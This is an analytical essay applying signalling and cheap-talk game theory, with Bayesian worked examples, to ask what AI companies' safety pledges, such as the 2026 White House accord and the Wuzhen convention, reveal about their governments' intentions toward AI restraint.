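# Company AI pledges as deniable signals of their governments' intentions

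## What it means for a company's pledge to speak for its government

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed an accord at the White House promising internal controls and outside audits for their most advanced AI systems, according to the news agency IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 4 November, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and other Chinese companies joined a state research academy in launching a "self-discipline convention" for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). What should a rival government conclude from either event?

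Companies made the commitments in both texts. An official in Beijing who reads the American accord, or one in Washington who reads the Chinese convention, may still take it as evidence of what the other government would accept, because governments care about companies of this size and can pressure them. If the other government is content to see its companies hold back, it might be willing to hold back itself on the right terms, or it might have let them make the pledges only because it saw no harm in them. That government can leave its intentions unclear, since it can always reply that the companies spoke for themselves.

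A company's **home state** is the country whose government has authority over it, usually where it is headquartered. A **champion firm** is a company whose success its government treats as a national interest. A **pledge of restraint** is a company's public promise to limit, test, slow or disclose its AI development beyond what the law requires. A **proxy signal** is a message about a government's intentions from someone who does not formally speak for that government. **Deniability** is the government's ability to deny that the message was its own without being shown to be wrong.

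The observer wants to know whether a government is restraint-preferring, meaning it would accept mutual limits on AI, or race-preferring, meaning it would not. Game theorists call a hidden characteristic like this a player's "type", which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as a variable that summarises private information. The observer starts with an estimate of how likely each type is (the prior) and updates it after seeing the pledge (the posterior). *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* explains the philosopher's view that a signal carries information about part of the world when it changes the probabilities of that part's possible states. By that standard, the observer learns nothing about the government from a pledge that both types would have let go ahead equally often, because the posterior equals the prior.

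*The Diplomacy of War and Peace* (Trager 2016) defines diplomacy as speech by state representatives that aims to influence events in the international system. A company's pledge is not diplomacy in this usual sense, because a chief executive represents shareholders. But governments have never paid attention only to diplomats. Trager's archival work on the sixty years between the Crimean War and the First World War found that only about half of the inferences in the documents of British foreign policy elites came from diplomatic encounters.

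### How far a government can stand behind a pledge

A government's involvement in a company's pledge can range from saying nothing about it to ordering it. The table lists five degrees. Examples without a named event are invented.

| Degree | What the government does | Example | What the government can still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates | Knows of the pledge and leaves it alone | A laboratory publishes a rule for testing its models before release, and no official comments | It had nothing to do with the pledge |
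| Encourages | Asks for the pledge or praises it | A minister welcomes a company's promise to delay a risky model | The company made its own decision |
| Convenes | Brings companies together and supplies the occasion, the staff or a draft | The Wuzhen convention of November 2026 | The industry agreed on the content |
| Co-signs | Adds an official's name to the text | The White House accord of September 2026 | The promises bind only the companies |
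| Compels | Makes the pledge a condition of a licence, a contract or access to a market | A regulator licenses only those companies that promise outside audits | The measure served domestic purposes and was no message to foreigners |

Deniability shrinks from row to row. A government that has said nothing can disown a pledge completely. One that hosted the meeting can disown the wording but would look foolish claiming that it disapproved. Once an official has signed, the government can hardly deny favouring the pledge and can deny only that it promised anything itself. That denial is still easier to make than one might expect. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reported that President Trump signed alongside the executives at the White House and called the accord "morally" binding, while the Speaker of the House described it as voluntary.

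Real cases do not always fit one row. The Chinese research academy was itself one of the convention's twenty founding members. Observers will see co-signing if they treat the academy as an arm of the state, and convening if they treat it as a technical institute. The setting supports the more official reading, since Premier Li Qiang had opened the same summit in Wuzhen the day before, according to Global Times' *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit* (2026).

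A pledge of restraint must go beyond what the law requires, so a company's promise to do something that a statute requires does not count. In the table, "compulsion" therefore means pressure short of a statute, such as an agency's power to withhold a licence.

A larger complication is that outsiders see only part of what a government does. If a ministry telephones a company and orders it to make a promise, that is compulsion, but from abroad it looks like toleration, and the ministry keeps all of its deniability. Deniability shrinks only when outsiders can document the government's involvement. A rival reading a pledge has to estimate both how far the government stood behind it and what that degree of support indicates about the government.

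### Signals, costs and indices

A company can announce that it takes safety seriously without giving anything up or committing itself to anything. Scholars call such a message **cheap talk**. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the standard reason for discounting it. Actors with benign intentions and actors with malign ones can send the same message equally easily, so an observer cannot use it to tell them apart.

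Cheap talk can still be informative in some cases. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982, as Trager recounts, that it becomes more precise as the two sides' preferences converge, and later models found that it can be informative even between adversaries. But every cheap-talk model also has a babbling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which nobody listens and so nobody has a reason to send accurate messages.

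A **costly signal** is a statement or act that costs the sender something at once, or later if the sender goes back on its word. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in a 2023 brief, *Decoding Intentions*, which distinguishes four mechanisms:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, for example a public promise to test and evaluate models.
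- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, as with large investments in testing facilities.
- Instalment costs fall due in the future, as with continuing verification or accounting for the chips in data centres.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them over time. CSET's example is investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret.

All four address the problem of credibility, which can be serious between states. The academic paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* opens with the point that when nobody can send a credible signal, bad outcomes can follow, including war.

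Game theorists define "costly" more narrowly than CSET does. In Trager's illustration, a message that costs $100 to send is a costly signal, but a free message that prompts someone else to take $100 from the sender is costless. Under that rule, a bare promise by an AI company is cheap talk even if breaking it would cause a scandal, because the scandal depends on how other people react. CSET's looser definition includes the scandal as a cost, and it suits AI pledges better because damage to its reputation is often the main consequence a company would face for breaking its word.

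Under either usage, the company bears the direct loss from keeping its pledge. A laboratory that delays a profitable model loses revenue, while its government loses something only to the extent that it treats the company's success as its own. This is why champion firms matter so much to the argument: a government that lets a champion firm slow down gives up a little of something it wants. If the company is marginal, or has promised only what it was going to do anyway, a government that prefers to race can allow the pledge without losing anything.

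The distinction between **signals** and **indices** describes what a rival looks at in the government's part of a pledge more closely than cost alone does. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, drew it in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a book about signalling and deception. As Snyder (2000) summarises it in *Robert Jervis*, an actor can send signals of its intentions "on the cheap", while indices of its expected behaviour are too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. A speech is a signal. Trager's examples of indices are a state's population and resources.

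Snyder treats the pair as forerunners of the terms cheap talk and costly signals, though the match is loose. A sender chooses a costly signal to convince somebody, but an index need not have an intended audience. Observers trust an index because they think it is hard to fake.

In the case of AI, the pledge is the company's signal. The company chose the words and hopes to benefit from the impression they make, so a rival should discount them accordingly. The government's permission is a different kind of evidence. Officials who let a national champion restrict itself may not have had a foreign audience in mind, so their conduct may reveal something about them that a communiqué would not. The permission could therefore serve as an index of the government even where the pledge is a poor guide to the company.

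A government's permission for a company's pledge is evidence of the government's intentions only if it had some legal or practical means of stopping the company. A race-preferring government must also have been more likely to refuse than a restraint-preferring one. The evidence would be strongest in what *Signaling Games* calls a verifiable information game, in which each type of sender has a signal that only that type can send. No company pledge comes close to this, because a race-preferring government can also let a company sign one.

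The observer's own theory of the other country also matters. In Yarhi-Milo's example, an official who believes that leaders start quarrels abroad to distract from trouble at home will read domestic unrest as an index of coming aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will consider unrest an unreliable indicator. Similarly, a government's silence about a company's pledge means much more to an observer who believes that companies in that country do nothing without approval than to one who thinks they do as they please.

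Indices can also be manipulated, a problem that Jervis's book addressed, according to Snyder. Officials who learn that foreigners study what they permit can start permitting things to impress them. The permission then becomes a signal rather than an index, and should be discounted like other signals.

Scholars have inferred governments' intentions from other people's conduct before. In Trager's summary, Jessica Weiss argued in 2013 that popular movements in autocracies raise the stakes of an international crisis for the regime, so the decision to tolerate them is part of the regime's signal. The parallel with AI pledges is partial at best, because a safety pledge doesn't threaten anyone in power the way crowds in the street can threaten the regime that lets them gather.

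Trager's own model of alliances is a closer analogy. In it, a strong state's private promise of support emboldens a weaker ally, and an adversary that never hears the promise can infer it from how the ally bargains in public. But the ally in the model is bold because it has backing, whereas an AI company may have many commercial reasons for a pledge that are unrelated to its government.

### What the government wants, what the company will do, and what binds

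People who discuss AI pledges often conflate three questions: what the government wants, what the company will do, and what the government will be bound to do. The answers can differ. A government may sincerely want mutual limits while the company that made the pledge quietly abandons it. A company may keep the exact terms of its pledge while its government continues rapid AI development through a military laboratory or a second company. A treaty may bind a government to limits that its present leaders dislike. CSET gives a related warning that the companies leading AI innovation may have interests at odds with those of their home countries.

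The proxy signal concerns only what the government wants. A broken pledge is therefore weak evidence that the government was insincere, and the lack of any legal obligation is no evidence that it opposes limits. A rival would need answers to all three questions before relying on an agreement, but knowing what the other side wants can help it decide whether to propose talks.

Here, a government wants limits if it is willing to accept mutual limits, whatever its reason. Yarhi-Milo separates an adversary's intentions, meaning its plans with regard to the status quo, from its motives for keeping or changing it. A government might accept limits because it fears accidents or because it fears losing, and a rival could negotiate with it in either case, at least for a while. Yarhi-Milo also describes opportunistic states, which would like a change in their favour but do not pursue one while they expect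 to lose a lot by trying. The AI counterpart would be a government that accepts limits this year and drops them when it sees a way to get ahead without losing much. Sorting governments into those that want limits and those that don't hides this case, which is probably the one a cautious rival worries about most.

Few researchers have studied the question directly. Signalling games in the narrow sense have two players, one informed and one not, whereas a pledge involves at least the company, its home state and a rival. CSET's brief comes fairly close, with case studies of government signals and of company signals about language models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* concludes that coupling public and private messages can be a powerful source of costly signalling. This is a judgement from case studies, and it does not show how much a rival government would change its estimate of another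 state's intentions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats companies, governments and universities as one system through which signals travel, but it examines what would lead companies to build socially beneficial technology rather than what their home states intend.

The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. It includes formal models, archives and experiments on how observers read unofficial messages, and earlier cases in which companies made commitments in place of their governments. Semi-official diplomacy offers a comparison, especially Track 1.5 talks, which are unofficial meetings that some officials attend. The Chinese and American AI pledges are the most direct evidence, but they are recent, and outsiders cannot yet read the files that would show how officials on the other side interpreted them.

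## Formal models: what a government's permission can reveal

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a pledge should make to a rival's estimate of the other government:

P(restraint-preferring, given the pledge) = a × prior ÷ [a × prior + b × (1 − prior)]

Here *a* is the probability that the pledge appears if the government prefers restraint, and *b* is the probability that it appears if the government prefers to race. The pledge raises the estimated probability that the government prefers restraint only if *a* is larger than *b*. How informative the pledge is depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, so a pledge that almost every government would allow is no more informative than one that almost no government would allow.

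### A worked example

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the other government prefers restraint. All the probabilities in this example are hypothetical, since nobody has measured them.

If the home state has no influence over its companies, they pledge when pledging suits their business. Then *a* equals *b* and the estimate stays at 0.30, however sincere the companies are.

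In the next case, the government has some influence over whether companies make pledges. Officials who want limits welcome pledges, so one appears with probability 0.8. Officials who prefer to race discourage some pledges, so one appears with probability 0.5 under them. A pledge therefore raises the estimated probability that officials want limits from 0.30 to (0.8 × 0.30) / (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.24 / 0.59 ≈ 0.41.

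Finally, suppose the rival sees the government punish a company for holding back, perhaps by cancelling its contracts. A government that prefers restraint does this with probability 0.05, and one that prefers to race does it with probability 0.30. The rival's estimate that the government prefers restraint falls to 0.015 ÷ 0.225, or 0.07.

| What the rival sees | Probability if restraint-preferring | Probability if race-preferring | Estimate afterwards |
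|---|---|---|---|
| A pledge, where the government has no influence | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| A pledge, where it has some influence | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| No pledge, where it has some influence | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| The government punishes restraint | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| The government leaves restraint unpunished | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Punishment moves the estimate much further than permission does, mainly because permission is so common. If race-preferring governments let half of all possible pledges through, the rival's estimate that the government prefers restraint would rise only to 0.46, even if every restraint-preferring government produced a pledge. Punishment has no such ceiling, because a rare act can still be many times more likely from one type of government than from the other. Officials can also permit a pledge by doing nothing, whereas punishing a national champion takes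 a decision, hurts something the government values, and usually leaves a record such as a terminated contract. The government would then find it hard to claim that the company acted alone.

Still, the fall to 0.07 depends on why governments punish companies. They also do so over taxes, corruption and personal quarrels. If a government that prefers restraint would take the same action with probability 0.15 for a reason like these, the estimate falls only to 0.18.

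A government that would punish restraint harshly may never have to, because its companies will see the danger and make no pledges. A lack of punishment is therefore weak evidence that a government tolerates restraint. A pledge is stronger evidence, since the company presumably knows its own government better than a foreigner does and expected not to be punished.

The six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 signed one text on one occasion at one government's invitation, so their signatures are closer to one piece of evidence than to six. A rival that treated each signature as a separate pledge with the probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 would multiply the odds by 1.6 six times and raise its estimate from 0.30 to 0.88. Multiplying only once gives 0.41, which is nearer the right answer.

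Whether a rise from 0.30 to 0.41 matters depends on the decision the rival faces. If the rival would gain two units from successful talks and lose one from fruitless ones, talks are worth trying once its estimate passes one third, so the pledge is enough to change its decision. A more suspicious rival that started at 0.10 would only reach 0.15 and still would not try talks.

### What permission costs a government

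The probabilities *a* and *b* differ only if permitting a pledge is harder for one type of government than for the other. The standard starting point for analysing this difficulty is Fearon (1997), *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, which contrasts tying hands with sinking costs, two of the four mechanisms introduced earlier. In Fearon's version, leaders tie their hands through audience costs, the penalties that domestic audiences impose on leaders who fail to follow through, and sink costs through acts such as mobilising troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits this analysis with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes a leader's later incentives, while a sunk cost can only show what the leader already wants.

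A government that merely permits a company's pledge has hardly committed itself. It promised nothing, so nobody at home can accuse it of breaking its word. If the company abandons the pledge, the company bears the audience costs.

The government may lose speed, however, because when a champion firm delays a model, its home state gets the economic and military benefits later. That loss is almost zero on the day of the pledge and grows week by week, and officials who change their minds can press the company to resume. In the terms of the CSET brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, lost speed resembles an instalment cost, except that the government can stop incurring it.

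More immediately, domestic allies who want the country to win the race, such as generals, investors or legislators, may blame the government for letting a company slow down. This blame is the nearest thing to a sunk cost in the arrangement. Deniability reduces it, because the government can tell its own generals, as well as foreigners, that the company acted alone.

Permission also sets a precedent. Once officials have let one company promise outside audits, they will find it awkward to call the next company disloyal for doing the same, and foreign negotiators can cite the case. This constrains the government slightly, and more so if an official has co-signed the pledge, since critics can then point to the signature.

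All of these costs are modest, which limits how much permission can reveal. In Kai Quek's experiments for *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, all four types of cost could improve credibility when they were high, but only reducible costs, which can be recovered, also did so when they were low. Lost speed is not a reducible cost. A government that wanted to sink substantial costs would do better to act itself, for instance by introducing licensing and registration rules for AI algorithms, which CSET also gives as an example of a sunk cost.

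An observer also has to work out the cost as the government saw it. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so a company's lost revenue is a poor measure of what its home state gave up. Costs can also be accidental, in which case they don't show that the government was willing to bear them. CSET's example is American signalling about "democratic AI", meaning AI designed around human rights and privacy, which risked a breach with partners who did not share those principles and exposed Washington to charges of hypocrisy.

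### Pooling

In a **pooling** equilibrium, both types of sender do the same thing, so the observer learns nothing from the action. Company pledges are prone to this because they can be so easy to make.

Suppose any government gains the same benefit from permitting a pledge. A race-preferring government loses more from the company's restraint than a restraint-preferring one does, since it cares more about speed. The government's decision reveals its type only if the benefit lies between the two losses. If the benefit exceeds both losses, both types permit the pledge, and if it is smaller than both, neither does. A promise to publish a safety policy causes almost no loss to either type, so both would probably permit it (a pooling outcome). A promise to stop training larger models for a year would be a much better test.

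The benefit may have nothing to do with restraint. A government may want its companies to sell abroad, where buyers and regulators ask for safety assurances. It may find a voluntary pledge easier than passing a law. The company may hope to prevent regulation or improve its reputation with customers and recruits. In each case, the pledge is good policy even for a government that fully intends to race.

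Companies have previously made statements about international rivalry with a domestic audience in mind. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies invoked competition with China to avoid oversight. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A foreign reader could mistake either his argument for speed or a company's pledge of restraint for a message from Washington.

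A rival may also be unable to tell how much a government gives up when one of its companies makes a pledge. When a company promises not to release a model of a certain power, its government gives up a good deal if the model is ready, but nothing if the company could not have built it. The two cases can look identical from abroad, and CSET notes that officials can misread signals when they lack the context to assess capabilities.

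### When the aggressive state has more to gain

So far the example has assumed that governments that prefer restraint are keener than others to be seen holding back. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) analyses a case where this assumption fails. It examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. "Restraint" in this sense is compatible with rapid development, so the results do not transfer directly to a company's promise to slow down. But the basic difficulty is the same, because in both cases a state wants to look harmless to a rival that cannot observe its intentions.

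In their model, State A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive and sends a signal. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both. If B holds back, A acquires a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against B. Only an aggressive A gains from using it.

Sunk costs cannot distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one here. Suppose, for illustration, that war costs each side 10 and that domination is worth 50 to an aggressive A. A restrained A would pay up to 10 for a signal that averts war, while an aggressive A would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the war and then gain domination. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs fail for the same reason, since the state pays them whatever it does later.

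A company's pledge could therefore make a rival government more suspicious. A race-preferring government might be especially eager to look harmless, perhaps hoping that its rival will relax export controls or slow its own laboratories. In that case, *b* would be larger than *a*. If the earlier probabilities are reversed, so that *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.8, the pledge lowers the rival's estimate from 0.30 to 0.21.

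There is reason to doubt that this happens often. In Patell and Guest's model, paying for the signal does not delay State A's advantage. A pledge that slows a champion firm does delay it, so a government that prefers to race should be less willing to allow the pledge. This argument applies only to pledges that slow a firm down, which a promise to publish test results does not do.

Tying hands works differently in the model. If the aggressive state would lose more by breaking its promise than it would gain from domination, both types make the promise and keep it. State B still cannot tell which type it faces, but it no longer needs to. The signal separates the types only in the odd case where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than leave its advantage unused. Permission for a company's pledge carries nothing close to so large a penalty, and even an explicit promise by the government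 might fall far short too. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking promises to foreign adversaries, particularly if the country seemed to benefit.

They also drop the assumption that a state's type is fixed. Leaders leave office, and those who stay can change their minds. State B should hold back only if the probability *p* that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gets its advantage is no greater than B's loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If B would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate up to a 10 per cent chance of this change. So even perfect knowledge of what a government wants today may not be enough to justify holding back.

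Patell and Guest address the objection that companies, not the American state, build advanced AI. They give three answers. The government can buy the capabilities, and has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. It may become more closely tied to the companies. And adversaries may believe in close links that don't exist. To support the third answer, they cite Xiao's research on Chinese military writing about AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. The Chinese writers consistently treated the laboratory's abilities as an extension of American state power.

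These answers are convincing about capabilities, since a state can take over or buy what a company has built, but less so about promises. A wary official in Beijing could, without contradiction, count an American company's models as American power and dismiss its pledge as public relations. Underestimating the models could be disastrous, while wrongly dismissing the pledge would mean a missed opportunity.

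Patell and Guest suggest a kind of escrow as a stronger signal. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. They consider such schemes speculative and well outside normal policy. By comparison, a government stakes little when it simply lets a company sign a pledge. But Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, where the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible. The rival then needs only enough reassurance to keep it from acting, and weaker measures may provide that.

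### The double effect of state control

The more control a government has over its companies, the more an observer can learn about the government's wishes from a company's pledge. But that control also makes the pledge a less reliable guide to what the company will do if those wishes change.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis on the diversion of civilian technology to military use, Kot (2025) argues that the more subordinate private firms are to the state, the more easily officials can press them to divert their technology. By extension, a government that can make a company hand over a model can presumably also make it drop a promise about the model.

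Kot describes several ways the Chinese state controls companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. In 2018 the central government required domestically listed companies to establish Communist Party cells. State bodies have also bought "golden shares", tiny stakes that can carry board seats and vetoes. A 1 per cent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese entity allowed the country's internet regulator to name a director, who reportedly has a veto over matters including what content may appear on the video app Douyin. The state also uses informal pressure. Regulators halted the stock market flotation of Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020, and Ma then disappeared from public view.

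An extension of the Bayesian example shows both effects. A company deciding alone makes the pledge with probability 0.6. When the government decides, the probability is 0.9 if the government prefers restraint and 0.3 if it prefers to race. Under loose control, where the government decides in one case out of five, the overall probability of a pledge is 0.66 with a restraint-preferring government and 0.54 with a race-preferring one. A pledge then raises the rival's estimate that the government prefers restraint from 0.30 to only 0.34. Under tight control, where the government decides in four cases out of five, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.36, and a pledge raises the estimate to 0.50.

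Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the government later turns against the pledge, and that it gets its way as often as it did at the start. Ignoring the company's own reasons for backing out, the pledge survives with probability 0.95 under loose control and 0.80 under tight control. Under tight control, the rival therefore learns more about the government but can rely less on the company to keep its pledge.

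CSET warns that companies' interests may diverge from those of their home states, which matters for both halves of this result. Divergence makes it harder for an observer to infer what the government wants. It might also lead a company to keep its promise after the government has lost interest, if the law and its shareholders allow it.

Tight control makes a pledge more informative only if race-preferring governments order fewer pledges than restraint-preferring ones. If race-preferring governments order just as many to hide their intentions, the estimate stays at 0.30 however tight the control. The company is then only speaking for its government, and its pledge should be discounted as much as an official's cheap talk.

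Observers can also misjudge how much control a government has over its companies. Kot treats the blurring of state and business largely as a matter of foreign perception, and reports that some scholars think the Party's influence on private firms has been more rhetorical than practical. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have majority non-state ownership. But Kot quotes former Secretary of State Antony Blinken as seeing "really no distinction between private companies and the state" in China. An American official who took that literally would read every Chinese company's pledge as a decision by Beijing, even if the company's marketing department had come up with it.

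## Formal models: whether deniability destroys the information

An obvious objection to the idea that a government can signal through a company's pledge is that the rival abroad and the critics at home read the same news about it. If the rival can infer that officials were behind the pledge, so can the generals and legislators who want to win the race, and the government suffers the political damage it hoped to avoid. If the officials' role is hidden from these critics, it is also hidden from the rival, who then learns nothing about the government's intentions.

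The objection holds if both audiences have the same evidence and an inference is all or nothing. But a rival considering a small concession may only need to think that the other government probably wants limits, while a legislator who accuses a president of holding the country back needs something closer to proof. A government can exploit that difference only if a blurred message still carries some information. Economists have studied this question since the early 1980s, mostly with experts, firms and investors in mind.

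### Why vague messages can be honest

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a Sender who knows a number and a Receiver who does not. The Sender sends a message, which does not itself affect either player's payoff, and the Receiver then takes an action that affects both. In the version economists use most, the number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The Receiver wants an action equal to the number, while the Sender wants one higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. For a government, the number might be how far it would go in limiting AI, and the action might be how much its rival concedes in return. The bias is then how much more the government wants its rival to concede than the rival would if it knew the government's real position.

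A Sender with any bias cannot credibly report the exact number, because it would always be tempted to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel showed that it can reveal only which of several intervals the number lies in. If the bias is 0.1, the most informative outcome has two intervals, below 0.3 and above it. The Receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the midpoints of the intervals. A Sender at exactly 0.3 is indifferent between these actions, because its ideal action, 0.4, is halfway between them. A Sender below 0.3 does better by reporting "low", and one above 0.3 by reporting "high". Once the bias reaches one quarter, only babbling is possible. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the original proof of the theorem and supplied a correct one.

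A vague message can therefore be informative, and precision can make a claim unbelievable. But this works only because Senders with different numbers want different actions. A government that wants the largest possible concession whatever its plans has no such reason to be honest. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an informative equilibrium may still exist in that case, but the Sender is then indifferent between all the messages it uses, which is a weak basis for trust between rivals. If the two sides' interests are directly opposed, talking gives neither side a better outcome than exchanging meaningless messages would.

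### Two audiences at once

Crawford and Sobel's Sender has only one audience, so their model leaves out the domestic critics. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) adds a second. The Sender knows which of two states is true, and each audience chooses between two actions based on what it believes. The Sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each audience.

The payoffs below are invented to apply the model to a pledge. Each is what the government gains or loses when an audience identifies the government's type correctly rather than incorrectly.

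| Audience that learns the truth | Restraint-preferring government | Race-preferring government |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | +3 | −1 |
| Domestic critics | −4 | +3 |

A government that prefers to race would lie to the rival in private, because the truth would lower its payoff by 1, and one that prefers restraint would lie to the critics in private. In public, the payoffs from the two audiences are summed, and the government that prefers restraint still loses 1 by being honest. No credible message is therefore possible in private or in public.

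If the critics are milder, so that the restraint-preferring government loses only 2 with them, honesty in public gains that government 1 and the race-preferring government 2. Both then tell the truth in public, though neither audience could have believed what it heard in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants a high bond rating and low wage demands, so it is tempted to lie to its creditors and its union in opposite directions. With AI, the critics a government fears are also the reason a rival might believe it, because a race-preferring government would not want its own supporters to think it favored restraint.

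Deniability can be added to the model through *k*, the probability that critics can act on what they hear. Farrell and Gibbons did not include this. With the payoffs in the table, the restraint-preferring government is honest if 3 − 4*k* is at least zero, and the race-preferring one if 3*k* − 1 is, so both are honest when *k* is between one third and three quarters. Above that range, there is too little deniability, and a government that wants limits will not risk showing it. Below it, there is so much deniability that a race-preferring government can pretend to want limits without losing support at home, so the rival has no reason to believe the message.

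Farrell and Gibbons also describe the opposite of discipline, which they call subversion. A Sender could be honest with one audience in private, but not when the other is also listening. They suggest that if every statement in treaty talks were public, playing to the public might leave "only vacuous posturing". This is a reason for governments to keep private channels. But a private channel helps only if the government would be honest with the rival when nobody else is listening, and the race-preferring government in the table would not be.

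A government may also be vague because it benefits from keeping others uncertain. In another of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a government plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods but wants residents of both to keep investing, so it does best by not revealing which one. Likewise, if a rival is already willing to talk and critics are still too unsure to attack, a government of either type gains nothing by clarifying its position. An ambiguous government is therefore not necessarily trying to send a message.

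The model leaves out reputation, and it assumes that each audience cares only about its own action and the truth, whereas domestic critics also care what the rival does. Its two states may also be too few. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of Sender and found cases, absent from the original model, in which private messages convey information but public ones are not credible. The opportunistic government described earlier, which accepts limits until it sees an easy way to get ahead, would be a natural third type. The basic idea has some laboratory support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding an audience changes communication between a sender and the first receiver.

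### Noise that makes honesty safe

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, everybody knows who is speaking. Both audiences see a company's pledge too, but neither is sure whether it speaks for the company or its government. Survey researchers deliberately create this kind of doubt with a method called randomised response.

A researcher who wants to know how many officials in a ministry have taken bribes can ask each one to toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If one in five has taken a bribe, 60 per cent will answer yes: the half who got heads and a fifth of the rest. The researcher knows the odds of the coin and can work back from 60 per cent to one in five. But a "yes" from any particular official raises the probability that he took a bribe only from 0.20 to 0.33, which is too little to justify dismissing him. The coin destroys some information,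 but direct questions would have produced hardly any, because most of the guilty would have denied taking bribes.

A company's commercial reasons for making a pledge give its government deniability, as the coin does for an official. Companies sometimes pledge restraint unprompted, so a government that did encourage a pledge can attribute it to commercial reasons. The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The researcher questions many officials, so the noise averages out, but a rival wants to know about one government. The researcher also knows the coin's odds, whereas no one knows how often AI companies would make pledges without encouragement.

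Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed in *Noisy talk* that noise can help even when the Sender is strategic and has no second audience to fear. They took Crawford and Sobel's model and added a small probability that the Receiver sees a random message instead of the one sent. The Receiver cannot tell whether the message is random.

Their worked example uses a bias of 0.1 and an error rate of 1 in 126. Without errors there are two intervals. With errors there are three, divided at 0.04 and 0.32. Senders in the lowest interval use nearly all the available messages, so an erroneous message almost certainly looks like one of theirs. The Receiver therefore hedges and responds to those messages with 0.10 instead of the interval's midpoint, 0.02. A Sender at zero wants 0.10, so it loses nothing by admitting that its number is low. Adding errors reduces the average squared distance between the Receiver's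 action and the truth from 0.0308 to 0.0300. It would be 0.0280 if the Receiver had the finer intervals without the errors, so the errors cancel much of the benefit of the finer intervals.

That is an improvement of less than 3 per cent, but the effect is larger in principle when interests are further apart. When the bias is between one quarter and one half, no message is informative without noise, but any noise short of total makes some communication possible. Blume and colleagues trace the idea to the game theorist Roger Myerson, who imagined a sender with a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two possible situations. If the pigeon does not arrive, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or never left, so staying silent doesn't reveal which situation the sender is in.

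Noise helps only by changing what the sender is willing to reveal, so it doesn't improve a message from somebody who would have been honest anyway. The model assumes that everybody knows the error rate and that errors affect all messages equally often. The second assumption is doubtful for AI pledges, because a company is more likely to make a cheap pledge unprompted than an expensive one. Blume and colleagues relaxed that assumption and found that noise can still produce much the same gain if some messages have a low enough error rate.

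### Companies as go-betweens

A company that makes a pledge with its government's encouragement is a sort of intermediary, and mediation theory has mixed results on what intermediaries can add. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) studied a neutral mediator who hears the informed party's private report and then recommends an action, which the decision-maker is free to ignore. They proved that in Crawford and Sobel's setting, no mediation rule can bring the average squared error below *b*(1 − *b*)/3 for a bias of *b*. At a bias of 0.1 this is 0.0300, exactly what the noisy channel achieved.

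In the model, the best mediator has to add noise to what the informed party reports. A mediator who only passes on or censors those reports is of no value, because the informed party could do the same alone. When the conflict of interest is small, with a bias of up to one eighth, two rounds of direct talk work as well as a good mediator. Between one eighth and one half, a mediator does better than any finite amount of direct talk. Above one half, neither mediation nor any of the alternatives helps.

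Hörner, Morelli and Squintani reached a related result in a model of conflict. In their model, a mediator can avoid revealing to a strong party that its opponent is weak, because it collects information in confidence, which simple direct talks don't allow. A government that fears looking weak to its rival or its own generals may value a go-between for the same reason.

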